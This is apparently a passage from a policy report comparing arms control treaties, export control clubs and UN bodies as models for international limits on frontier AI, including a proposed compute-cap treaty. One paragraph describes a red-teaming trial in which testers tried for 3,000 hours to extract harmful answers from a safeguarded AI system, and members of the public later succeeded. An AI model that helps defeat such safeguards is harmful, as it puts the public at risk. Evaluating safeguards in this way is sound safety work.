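The usual case for verification is that chemical stockpiles were destroyed under a treaty with inspectors, while the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme under a treaty without them. Comparing the treaties by use in war gives a different result. No state is confirmed to have used biological weapons in war since the biological treaty took effect in 1975, whereas Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons while a member of the chemical treaty. The claim that inspectors helped willing governments disarm together and produced evidence against an unwilling one is better supported, but it still needs testing against other differences between the two bans.

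Military usefulness is one possible explanation for why the two bans had different results. Armies in the 1980s had protective suits and masks, and the superpowers had other weapons, so giving up chemical stockpiles weakened them less than the tonnage suggests. But usefulness alone can't explain the difference, because Soviet leaders spent heavily on biological weapons even though American officials thought they had little military value. That American view may instead help explain why negotiators accepted a treaty without inspectors.

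The two treaties were also negotiated in different political conditions. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its soil when diplomats wrote the biological treaty, but had accepted them for missiles by the time they finished the chemical one after the Cold War. The Soviet biological programme therefore can't be compared with a chemical ban under inspection, because there was no chemical inspectorate at the time. Both treaties have been in force since 1997, and there have been more proven violations of the chemical ban since then, but that comparison is also unfair because inspectors make violations easier to prove. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes, but no international body can check.

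Industry helped decide which treaty got inspectors. Chemical companies had an image problem after decades of association with poison gas, and they hosted trial inspections and helped negotiators work out managed access. American manufacturers also lobbied for ratification, partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Drug and biotechnology companies had more to fear from inspections, since a single sample might contain a valuable strain, and the American industry opposed routine visits. States therefore introduced inspections where cooperation was already easier, though this doesn't show that inspections are ineffective.

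The strongest rival explanation is that biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and production leaves residues that laboratories can identify years later. A biologist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample, destroy the bacteria before an inspection and use the same equipment to make vaccines. Even a well-staffed biological inspectorate might therefore find less than the OPCW does.

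Iraq provides a rare test, because the UN sent inspectors to look for biological weapons there after the 1991 Gulf War. They visited the main production plant that year and were told that it made animal feed. By 1995 they had traced imports of many tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq then admitted producing biological agents and, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, admitted putting them into weapons. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, but in Iraq it took them four years, with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that went far beyond the 2001 protocol.

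## Which states need to be members, and what makes them join, stay or leave?

With rare exceptions such as Iraq, which had inspections forced on it, states are subject to an international body only if they agreed to join it, and most members can leave. Founders therefore have to decide which states to invite, what to offer them and how difficult to make leaving.

The basic choice is between a universal organisation, open to every state, and a club with restricted membership. A universal organisation has greater reach. A company can't easily escape the Chemical Weapons Convention by moving its plant abroad, because almost every country it could move to is a member. Governments also accept rules more readily when they had a say in writing them. A club gives up some of this reach and legitimacy, but its members are more alike and can agree sooner on stricter rules.

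States outside the export control clubs often resent them. The four main clubs are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* says that China and several developing countries complained at the UN in 2023 that these clubs unduly restrict exports for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly adopted a third resolution on the subject in 2024. A survey by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, says the resolution highlighted criticism from many states.

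A club's rules can still spread beyond its members. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most governments lack the experts to write their own list of controlled goods, so many copy the lists written by small clubs of exporting countries. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes these lists as de facto international standards. The countries that copy them have no vote on what they contain, though, and don't receive the club members' confidential reports about suspicious buyers.

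### The states that hold the technology

Wide membership is worth little if the states that most need to be bound stay out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons, but it has not removed any warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the first START treaty when they signed it in 1991, and it required each of them to cut its long-range warheads from more than 10,000 to 6,000.

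After the First World War, the League of Nations tried to set up international licensing of the arms trade. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes how a 1919 convention suffered because the United States, which many saw as the key state, did not ratify it. American officials objected to the signatories controlling the arms trade. Other exporters had little reason to restrict their sales while American firms could take the orders they turned down.

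An agreement can survive the absence of some states. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and all three acquired nuclear weapons, yet most other countries remained members. The greater damage came when Pakistan, an outsider, became a supplier through A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology to treaty members. An AI developer outside an agreement could supply everyone at once by publishing a model's weights.

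The United States and China matter most for frontier AI. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If that gap holds, an agreement that bound only American companies could delay them by about seven months before Chinese companies caught up. An agreement without the United States would leave out the most advanced developers.

### Seats on the board

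In a large organisation, a smaller board makes many of the decisions, so a state's influence depends on its chance of getting a seat. The IAEA and the OPCW both reserve some seats for technically advanced states and allocate others by region, but in a different order.

The IAEA gives 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors to states that lead in nuclear capability, ten of them chosen regardless of region. The General Conference fills the other 22 seats, taking regional balance into account.

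The Chemical Weapons Convention first divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council by region. Western states get ten, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five, while the last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, some seats should normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries: five in the West, four in Asia, three each in Africa and Latin America, and one in Eastern Europe. These 16 seats make up 39% of the council, close to the IAEA's 37%, but the OPCW's rule favours regional leaders, some of which would rank low worldwide.

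No leading state has a veto on the IAEA's Board or the OPCW's Council. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution finding Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against it. The OPCW's Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and the OPCW's plenary can vote when consensus fails. In 2021 the plenary suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, despite Russian opposition.

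Great powers probably tolerate being outvoted in these bodies because the harshest measures, such as sanctions, are left to the Security Council, where they have a veto. Accepting a board that could order a country to stop training its best AI model would be a much bigger concession.

### What consensus costs

The export control clubs decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.98, the chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.98^*n*. The table applies this formula to the clubs when they began and at the end of 2023.

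| Body | First members | Chance that all agree | Members in 2023 | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | 87% | 48 | 38% |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | 87% | 35 | 49% |
| Australia Group | 15 | 74% | 43 | 42% |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 | 51% | 42 | 43% |
| A body the size of the OPCW | – | – | 193 | 2% |

Real diplomacy differs from this toy model in several ways. Governments don't decide independently. Of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, 26 belong to the European Union. If those 26 always took the same position, there would be only 17 separate decisions, and the chance of agreement would rise from 43% to 71%. Diplomats also rewrite a proposal until nobody objects, so more proposals pass than the model predicts, but often in a weaker form. Most importantly, the model treats all members as equally willing to agree. If one state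 rejects everything, the chance of agreement is zero, however many members there are.

Voting prevents a single hostile member from blocking a decision. If 193 states each had a 75% chance of accepting a proposal, at least two thirds of them would accept it more than 99% of the time. But a state may ignore a decision it voted against, or leave the institution. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium argues that although consensus is harder to reach, it makes all members more likely to carry out the decision.

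Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most developed countries and most developing ones, and the new limits bind all members. In practice members have settled these questions by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

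### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement grew out of CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western states kept military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members had a common enemy. When they began to design a successor in 1993, they wanted to help Russia reach the world market for high technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia became a founding member in 1996. The new group aimed to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons anywhere, instead of targeting a particular country.

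This worked fairly well until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most other members then wanted to keep chips and machine tools from Russia, but Russia could veto any addition to the control list. The group's talks are confidential, and the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked controls on emerging technologies. In 2026, SIPRI described the veto as arguably the most serious challenge to the export control groups.

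Russia has blocked some updates to the control list, but not all. In December 2025, members updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The blocked proposals concern newer technologies. SIPRI mentions quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as subjects that members discussed within the Arrangement and then controlled by other means.

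Because EU law mostly copies the clubs' decisions, a Russian veto in Vienna also stopped the EU from updating its common controls. The European Commission explained in 2024 that the EU had almost no power to adopt common controls that the clubs had not agreed. Several EU countries began writing national lists in 2023, and the Commission worried about a patchwork of rules inside the single market.

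Coalitions gradually began to adopt controls that the export control clubs had not agreed on. In 2022 a group of states formed the Global Export Control Coalition to restrict trade with Russia and Belarus, and by 2024 it had 39 members. In September 2024 the United States created a legal framework for adopting controls with allies outside the clubs. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that the listed goods need a licence for export worldwide, but that a new exception covers some exports to countries with equivalent controls. This gives other countries a reason to adopt such controls.

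The EU followed in November 2025 and Britain adopted similar entries the next month, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a further update that includes advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update draws partly on extra commitments that EU countries had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU thus acted on a partial agreement among Wassenaar members.

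Observers disagree about how well the old club, Wassenaar, still works. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarises an analysis from the London think tank IISS that refers to a "collapse of consensus". SIPRI points out that the clubs still function and that proposals to replace them have gained little support. The evidence favours SIPRI's view, since the coalition's members worked out many of their new controls in Wassenaar meetings. But members now use Wassenaar partly to draft rules that it can't adopt itself.

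The coalitions lose little by leaving Russia out, because Russia makes few of the goods in question and is one of their targets. China's absence is more serious. It applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on sensitive exports and the application stalled. Since 2023 China has built up its own controls on critical minerals, partly in response to American limits on chip exports, and has used them against Japan and European companies. SIPRI suggests reviewing China's old applications, hoping that membership would bring its controls closer to the common lists. Membership could help control ordinary weapons technology, but it would also give China a veto over the chip controls the United States aims at it.

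The Wassenaar Arrangement also requires consensus to admit members, and it has admitted no one since India in 2017. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that blames Russia for holding up the country's entry. American support has also weakened. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

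### Giving states a reason to join

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, they got an acknowledged right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of help with it, and an undertaking from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW similarly offers its members support for peaceful chemistry.

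About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined soon afterwards. It is hard to say how much the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology contributed to these outcomes, because other factors may also explain them. South Africa was ending its isolation, the three former Soviet republics received money and security assurances, and many other members rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

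The bargain also has a drawback, because the civilian nuclear help it offers is close to the weapons work it restricts. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann, who co-wrote the favourable estimate of the treaty's effect, found in other work that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Countries that want a bomb may also seek more help, so the link may not be entirely causal.

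The Indian test led seven supplier states to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group made full safeguards a condition for buying the most sensitive nuclear goods, which made it harder for countries outside the NPT to buy them. It exempted India from this condition in 2008, after American lobbying. India then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and it has never signed the NPT. A large enough country can sometimes wait until others give it the benefits of membership without the obligations.

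The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries stronger inducements to join. They got an extra ten years to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid the added cost of switching to substitutes. Richer members have put more than $4 billion into the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after negotiators agreed to create it.

The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Such limits put more pressure on non-members as membership grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 points by avoiding the phase-out and would lose 25 points if it lost all its trade in these goods. It does better to join only if members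 account for more than 40% of that trade. When it joins, the countries still outside lose more trade.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But the treaty had an easier task than most because a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Its success therefore suggests that money and trade limits can bring in reluctant states, but it is weaker evidence that they could make states give up something they can't replace.

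For AI, the trade limit would probably apply to chips and cloud computing, which a few countries supply. The reward could be access to advanced models through a service that the provider can monitor and switch off. That would be safer than handing over the models' weights, but a government might doubt a benefit that the provider can withdraw.

### How states leave

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Most of the terms below come from Finke's survey.

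| Agreement | Notice | Must give reasons | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | No one |
| New START | 3 months | Yes | No one |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer in wartime | Yes | No one |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan |
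| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year, after the first three | No | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first four | No | No one |

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared the suspension over, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006. North Korea had used its years in the treaty to build up its nuclear industry, and the notice period did not stop it from using that industry for weapons.

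A state can also stop complying without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any legally binding limits.

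A government that isn't sure how a technology will develop may refuse to sign a treaty it can't leave, or may sign and then cheat. An exit clause gives it a lawful way out and gives the other members some warning before it leaves.

### When a limit on AI should end

Finke applies these lessons to a treaty that caps the compute used to train an AI model. In the scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, some less capable states have not, and no member can remotely halt another's training. The treaty would need terms for when members may raise the cap. None of the older treaties in the survey offers a precedent, because they specify how a member can leave early but do not define success.

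Finke judges possible conditions for ending the cap by four criteria, in order of importance: how well they track the real danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can tell that members have met them, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed time limit is clear and familiar, but it is unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents is also easy to observe, but it is weak evidence of what would happen without the cap, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident.

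Progress in safety is the condition for relaxing the cap that tracks the danger best, but it is hard to define. A treaty could require an AI system that withstands determined attempts to misuse it. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the cap too soon.

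Finke therefore proposes postponing the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Because AI develops much faster than ozone loss did, the AI treaty would impose its limits from the start.

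Under Finke's proposal, a member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outside state has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest frontier data centre to be completed took about four months to build, so members that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the rival's centre opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 past agreements that other researchers had analysed.

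The estimate depends on members seeing the construction immediately. If they took two months to notice, the rival could start training two months before they were free to respond. The four months must also protect members from one another, which the calculation leaves out. A member that left to race ahead would already have its data centres, and the others would have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare a response. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

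The end of the five years may be a greater weakness than the notice period. If members could not agree on the conditions for raising the cap, extending the treaty by two years would also require their agreement. With NATO's 32 members and China as parties, all 33 would agree 51% of the time in the toy model. A veto could end existing controls, whereas in the Wassenaar Arrangement it prevents new ones. Finke suggests a variation in which the treaty could enter its next phase with the agreement of a chosen group of members. The United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to that group, and if it had to be unanimous, either could still block an agreement.

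## Does it help to be part of the United Nations?

Founders also have to decide how closely to tie a new body to the United Nations. A close tie can bring legitimacy, nearly universal membership and a route to the Security Council, which can order all states to impose sanctions. It can also bring vetoes, unrelated political quarrels and a shortage of money. Iran and Syria are useful tests because in each case the Security Council worked alongside a technical organisation with its own treaty. Russia could veto action in the Council, but it had no veto in the technical organisations and could be outvoted there.

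### Degrees of attachment

| Attachment | Examples | Money | Members | Who chooses the head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | UN Environment Programme | UN regular budget and donations | All UN members | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's nomination | General Assembly |
| Security Council resolution | Expert panels on sanctions | UN regular budget | None; the Council's 15 members oversee it | Secretary-General, with the Council's agreement | Security Council |
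| Specialised agency | ICAO, International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Its own members' dues | States that join its treaty | Its own governing bodies | UN Economic and Social Council |
| Own treaty plus an agreement with the UN | IAEA, OPCW | Its own members' dues, some donations | States that join its treaty | Its own governing bodies | IAEA: General Assembly and Security Council; OPCW: its members, while keeping the UN informed |
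| None | FATF, Wassenaar Arrangement | Members' contributions | States that existing members admit | Members | Members |

The UN can set up a body quickly by resolution, because no parliament has to ratify a treaty. But the body depends on the UN for its mandate and often on donors for its money. The UN Environment Programme, for example, gets only about 5% of its income from the UN's regular budget. The Secretary-General also has a large say in who runs such bodies, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. António Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance.

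Specialised agencies are more independent than their place in the UN system suggests. The General Assembly can comment on ICAO's budget but can't change it, and no state has a veto in ICAO. Even a great power can lose its seat on ICAO's governing council, as Russia did in 2022. The IAEA's founders chose a different status for it because nuclear work affects security and they wanted the Agency to report directly to the Security Council.

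FATF has no formal tie to the UN and only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, mostly through regional sister bodies. A poor rating can make foreign banks wary of a country, which gives governments a reason to cooperate. In 2005 the Security Council also urged all states to apply FATF's recommendations, so an organisation can gain some of the UN's authority without being part of it.

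### What the tie adds and what it costs

The UN can sometimes act where a treaty body can't, because nearly every state belongs to the UN. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, notes that the OPCW did not try to verify reports of chemical attacks in Syria until the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Secretary-General had a separate power to investigate them, and a UN team with OPCW support confirmed the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus. The team still needed the Syrian government's permission to enter. The Security Council then passed a resolution that made the plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons binding.

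The Council also imposes the strongest penalties. Findlay observes that governments leave enforcement vague when they write weapons treaties because it might be used against them. A treaty body can sometimes expel a member, but expulsion frees the offender from the body's pressure.

One disadvantage of being part of the UN is that a body inherits its disputes over who counts as a state. Since 1971 the UN has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and its agencies follow that decision. Taiwan therefore has no seat at ICAO, and it would probably have none in a UN body for AI, although it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A body can still oversee activity in Taiwan without admitting it as a member. The IAEA does this by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States.

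Such disputes can also reduce an agency's funding. When UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, a US law from the 1990s required the country to stop paying its dues. UNESCO lost 22% of its budget over a question unrelated to its work.

Bloc politics is harder to blame on the UN, because any body run by governments is political. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has a seat on the IAEA's Board, where it helps to judge the treaty's members. According to Findlay, India was usually lenient towards Iran until 2005, when it began voting against Iran while seeking a nuclear deal with the United States. He compares such proceedings to an impeachment, which uses judicial language to reach a political decision.

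### Iran: one route, two results

In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour. That July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and between December 2006 and June 2010 it passed four rounds of sanctions, again with Russian and Chinese support. The sanctions restricted trade in nuclear and missile goods, froze assets and banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran.

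Iran kept enriching uranium, going from a single group of 164 centrifuges running in April 2006 to about 19,000 installed by late 2013. It agreed to limits in the 2015 deal, but it is hard to tell how much the UN contributed to that. American and European sanctions on Iranian oil and banks, which became much tougher in 2012, probably did more economic damage than the UN's. The UN resolutions made it easier for other governments to join in.

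Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed the deal and lifted the UN sanctions, with an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them:

1. A party to the deal tells the Council that another party is seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

Normally, Russia could have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions. The drafters of snapback made enforcement easier by holding the vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back with a veto.

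The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members held that it had given up that right, and the sanctions did not return. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and got four, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions came back on 27 September 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

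Russia, China and Iran say this was illegal. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notice was invalid. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia also claims Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, taking the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. Britain says the sanctions remain "fully in force" and bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel of Experts Veto* (2026). No court automatically rules on such a dispute, so each government acts on its own interpretation.

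Snapback restored the sanctions but could not make the Council carry them out. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee them, but Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that Russia and China blocked its work by rejecting its legitimacy. A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations, but it never got any members because the Council had to agree on them by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026, eleven Council members supported a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it.

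Resolution 2231 could have protected the monitoring in the same way as the sanctions, for example by keeping the panel in place until the Council voted to end it. Russia and China might then have rejected the resolution in 2015. Even with such a rule, they could still trade with Iran and ignore the panel's reports.

Western governments are now looking for a substitute outside the Security Council. After a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team. The Associated Press mentions a similar team as one possibility for Iran. In *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, Massoud (2026) reported in October that Washington was seeking a new multilateral body. A team outside the Council can publish evidence, but Russia and China have little reason to answer its questions.

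On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). One Board member couldn't vote because it was behind on its dues. This time Russia and China voted against. In Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Davenport and Rostampour judge that the Council is unlikely to act.

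The IAEA's Statute and the Council's voting rules were the same in 2006 and 2026, so they can't explain the different results. The main change was in what Russia and China wanted, but another big difference was that, by 2026, the United States and Israel had bombed the sites inspectors were asking to see. Being able to refer a case to the Security Council is valuable when the permanent members already agree, but it can't make them agree.

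### Syria: going around the veto

In 2014 an OPCW mission began investigating reports of chemical attacks in Syria, but it could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas.

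The investigators needed the Security Council to renew their mandate. In October 2017, they were about to report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal on 24 October, and two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia called their methods flawed and vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the investigation ended.

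Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the member states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators. The 77% majority exceeded the two thirds required. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign such a power. Its opponents replied that the Convention lets members take the measures they need to ensure compliance. That November the members approved the budget for the new work by 99 votes to 27.

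Findlay notes that the new power applies only to Syria, although other members can ask the OPCW for help with their own investigations. The OPCW used it to reach the finding on the Latamenah attacks that led members to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not lead to UN sanctions, which Russia could still veto.

Syria is therefore good evidence that an organisation with its own treaty and majority voting can continue an investigation after the Security Council has stopped it. It is weaker evidence against the UN as a whole, because the General Assembly has no veto either. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked, the Assembly voted 105 to 15 to create a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. Donors paid for it at first, and it later moved to the regular UN budget. For the founders of a new organisation, which decisions need the Council's approval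 matters more than whether the organisation is part of the UN.

### The case for putting AI under the UN

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that the need for global standards for AI made the UN the ideal place to agree on them. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the IAEA. The General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither regulates AI.

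Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, make the case for the UN as the only forum where every affected country has a seat. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Existing international initiatives on AI leave out 118 countries. Camelli and de Mooij accept that clubs such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they argue that rules written by a few leading states would reflect those states' power.

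They want the dialogue to lead to a single negotiated framework, with annexes on subjects such as testing frontier models and sharing access to compute. They say work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when states combined scattered efforts in one agreement. Migration is a poor precedent for strong rules, though, because the UN's 2018 compact is not legally binding and the United States rejected it.

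Legitimacy could have practical value in governing AI. Countries without frontier developers still host data centres, buy AI services and suffer from misuse, so a safety regime needs them to share incident reports or stop companies from moving to escape the rules. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes that the UN concentrate on problems that countries can't handle alone. She suggests that it monitor AI incidents, so that each country doesn't have to build its own system (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

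### The case against

In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the AI panel and dialogue by consensus. A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

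The United States was the only large country to object, but its opposition is a much bigger problem for AI than the vote suggests because it is home to the most advanced developers. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the panel, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on winning over the US government. He called that "an extremely uphill task". He also complained that AI companies ask governments to act together on safety but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions.

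China is more favourable to the UN, which is one reason some other governments are wary of it. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with developing countries to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference during negotiations on the UN's 2024 digital compact. A government that sees inspection as interference may support a UN forum because the forum has no inspection powers.

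Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, objects to a single UN agency for a different reason. Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI are separate problems that need different experts and rules. Governments broadly agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous but had no similar agreement on the long-term risks of AI. He proposes that existing UN agencies handle AI in their own fields, mainly through voluntary standards. His argument works against an agency responsible for all of AI, but it has less force against one with a narrow task, such as checking the safety of frontier models.

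Funding is another weakness. The UN gave the dialogue no new funds from its regular budget, and Chatham House reports that the UN office supporting both AI bodies will apparently depend on donations, including from technology companies. Lall found that income from sources other than governments can help an organisation resist political pressure, but in this case some of the donors would be companies whose products the panel assesses.

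Supporters and opponents of placing AI governance within the UN agree that a few countries control most of the technology. Supporters conclude that the other countries need a forum, while opponents conclude that such a forum couldn't control the leading countries. They are partly talking about different tasks. The UN is well placed to assess risks, spread knowledge and hear complaints, which all benefit from wide membership, but it is badly placed to restrain the leading developers.

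Being able to refer violations to the Security Council would help less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains countries other than the Council's five permanent members, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can each veto any sanction against themselves. The Council might still act against a third country that trained a dangerous model, if both wanted it to. Penalties for breaking an agreement that binds those two would have to come from outside the Council. For example, the agreement's other members could cut off the violator's supply of chips.

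### Leaving out military AI

The resolution that created the UN's AI panel and dialogue excludes military uses. States discuss those separately, through General Assembly resolutions and a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. According to Nabil, such a split is attractive because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree strongly over military AI. In late 2023, India and Russia voted against even a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. He expects the UN to achieve more if it gains experience with civilian questions first.

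Aviation is an encouraging precedent, though civil and military uses are easier to separate there than in AI. ICAO's founding treaty covers civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service, and governments have cooperated on air safety under it since the 1940s. Airliners and fighter jets are easy to tell apart and come off different production lines, whereas the same frontier AI model may write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

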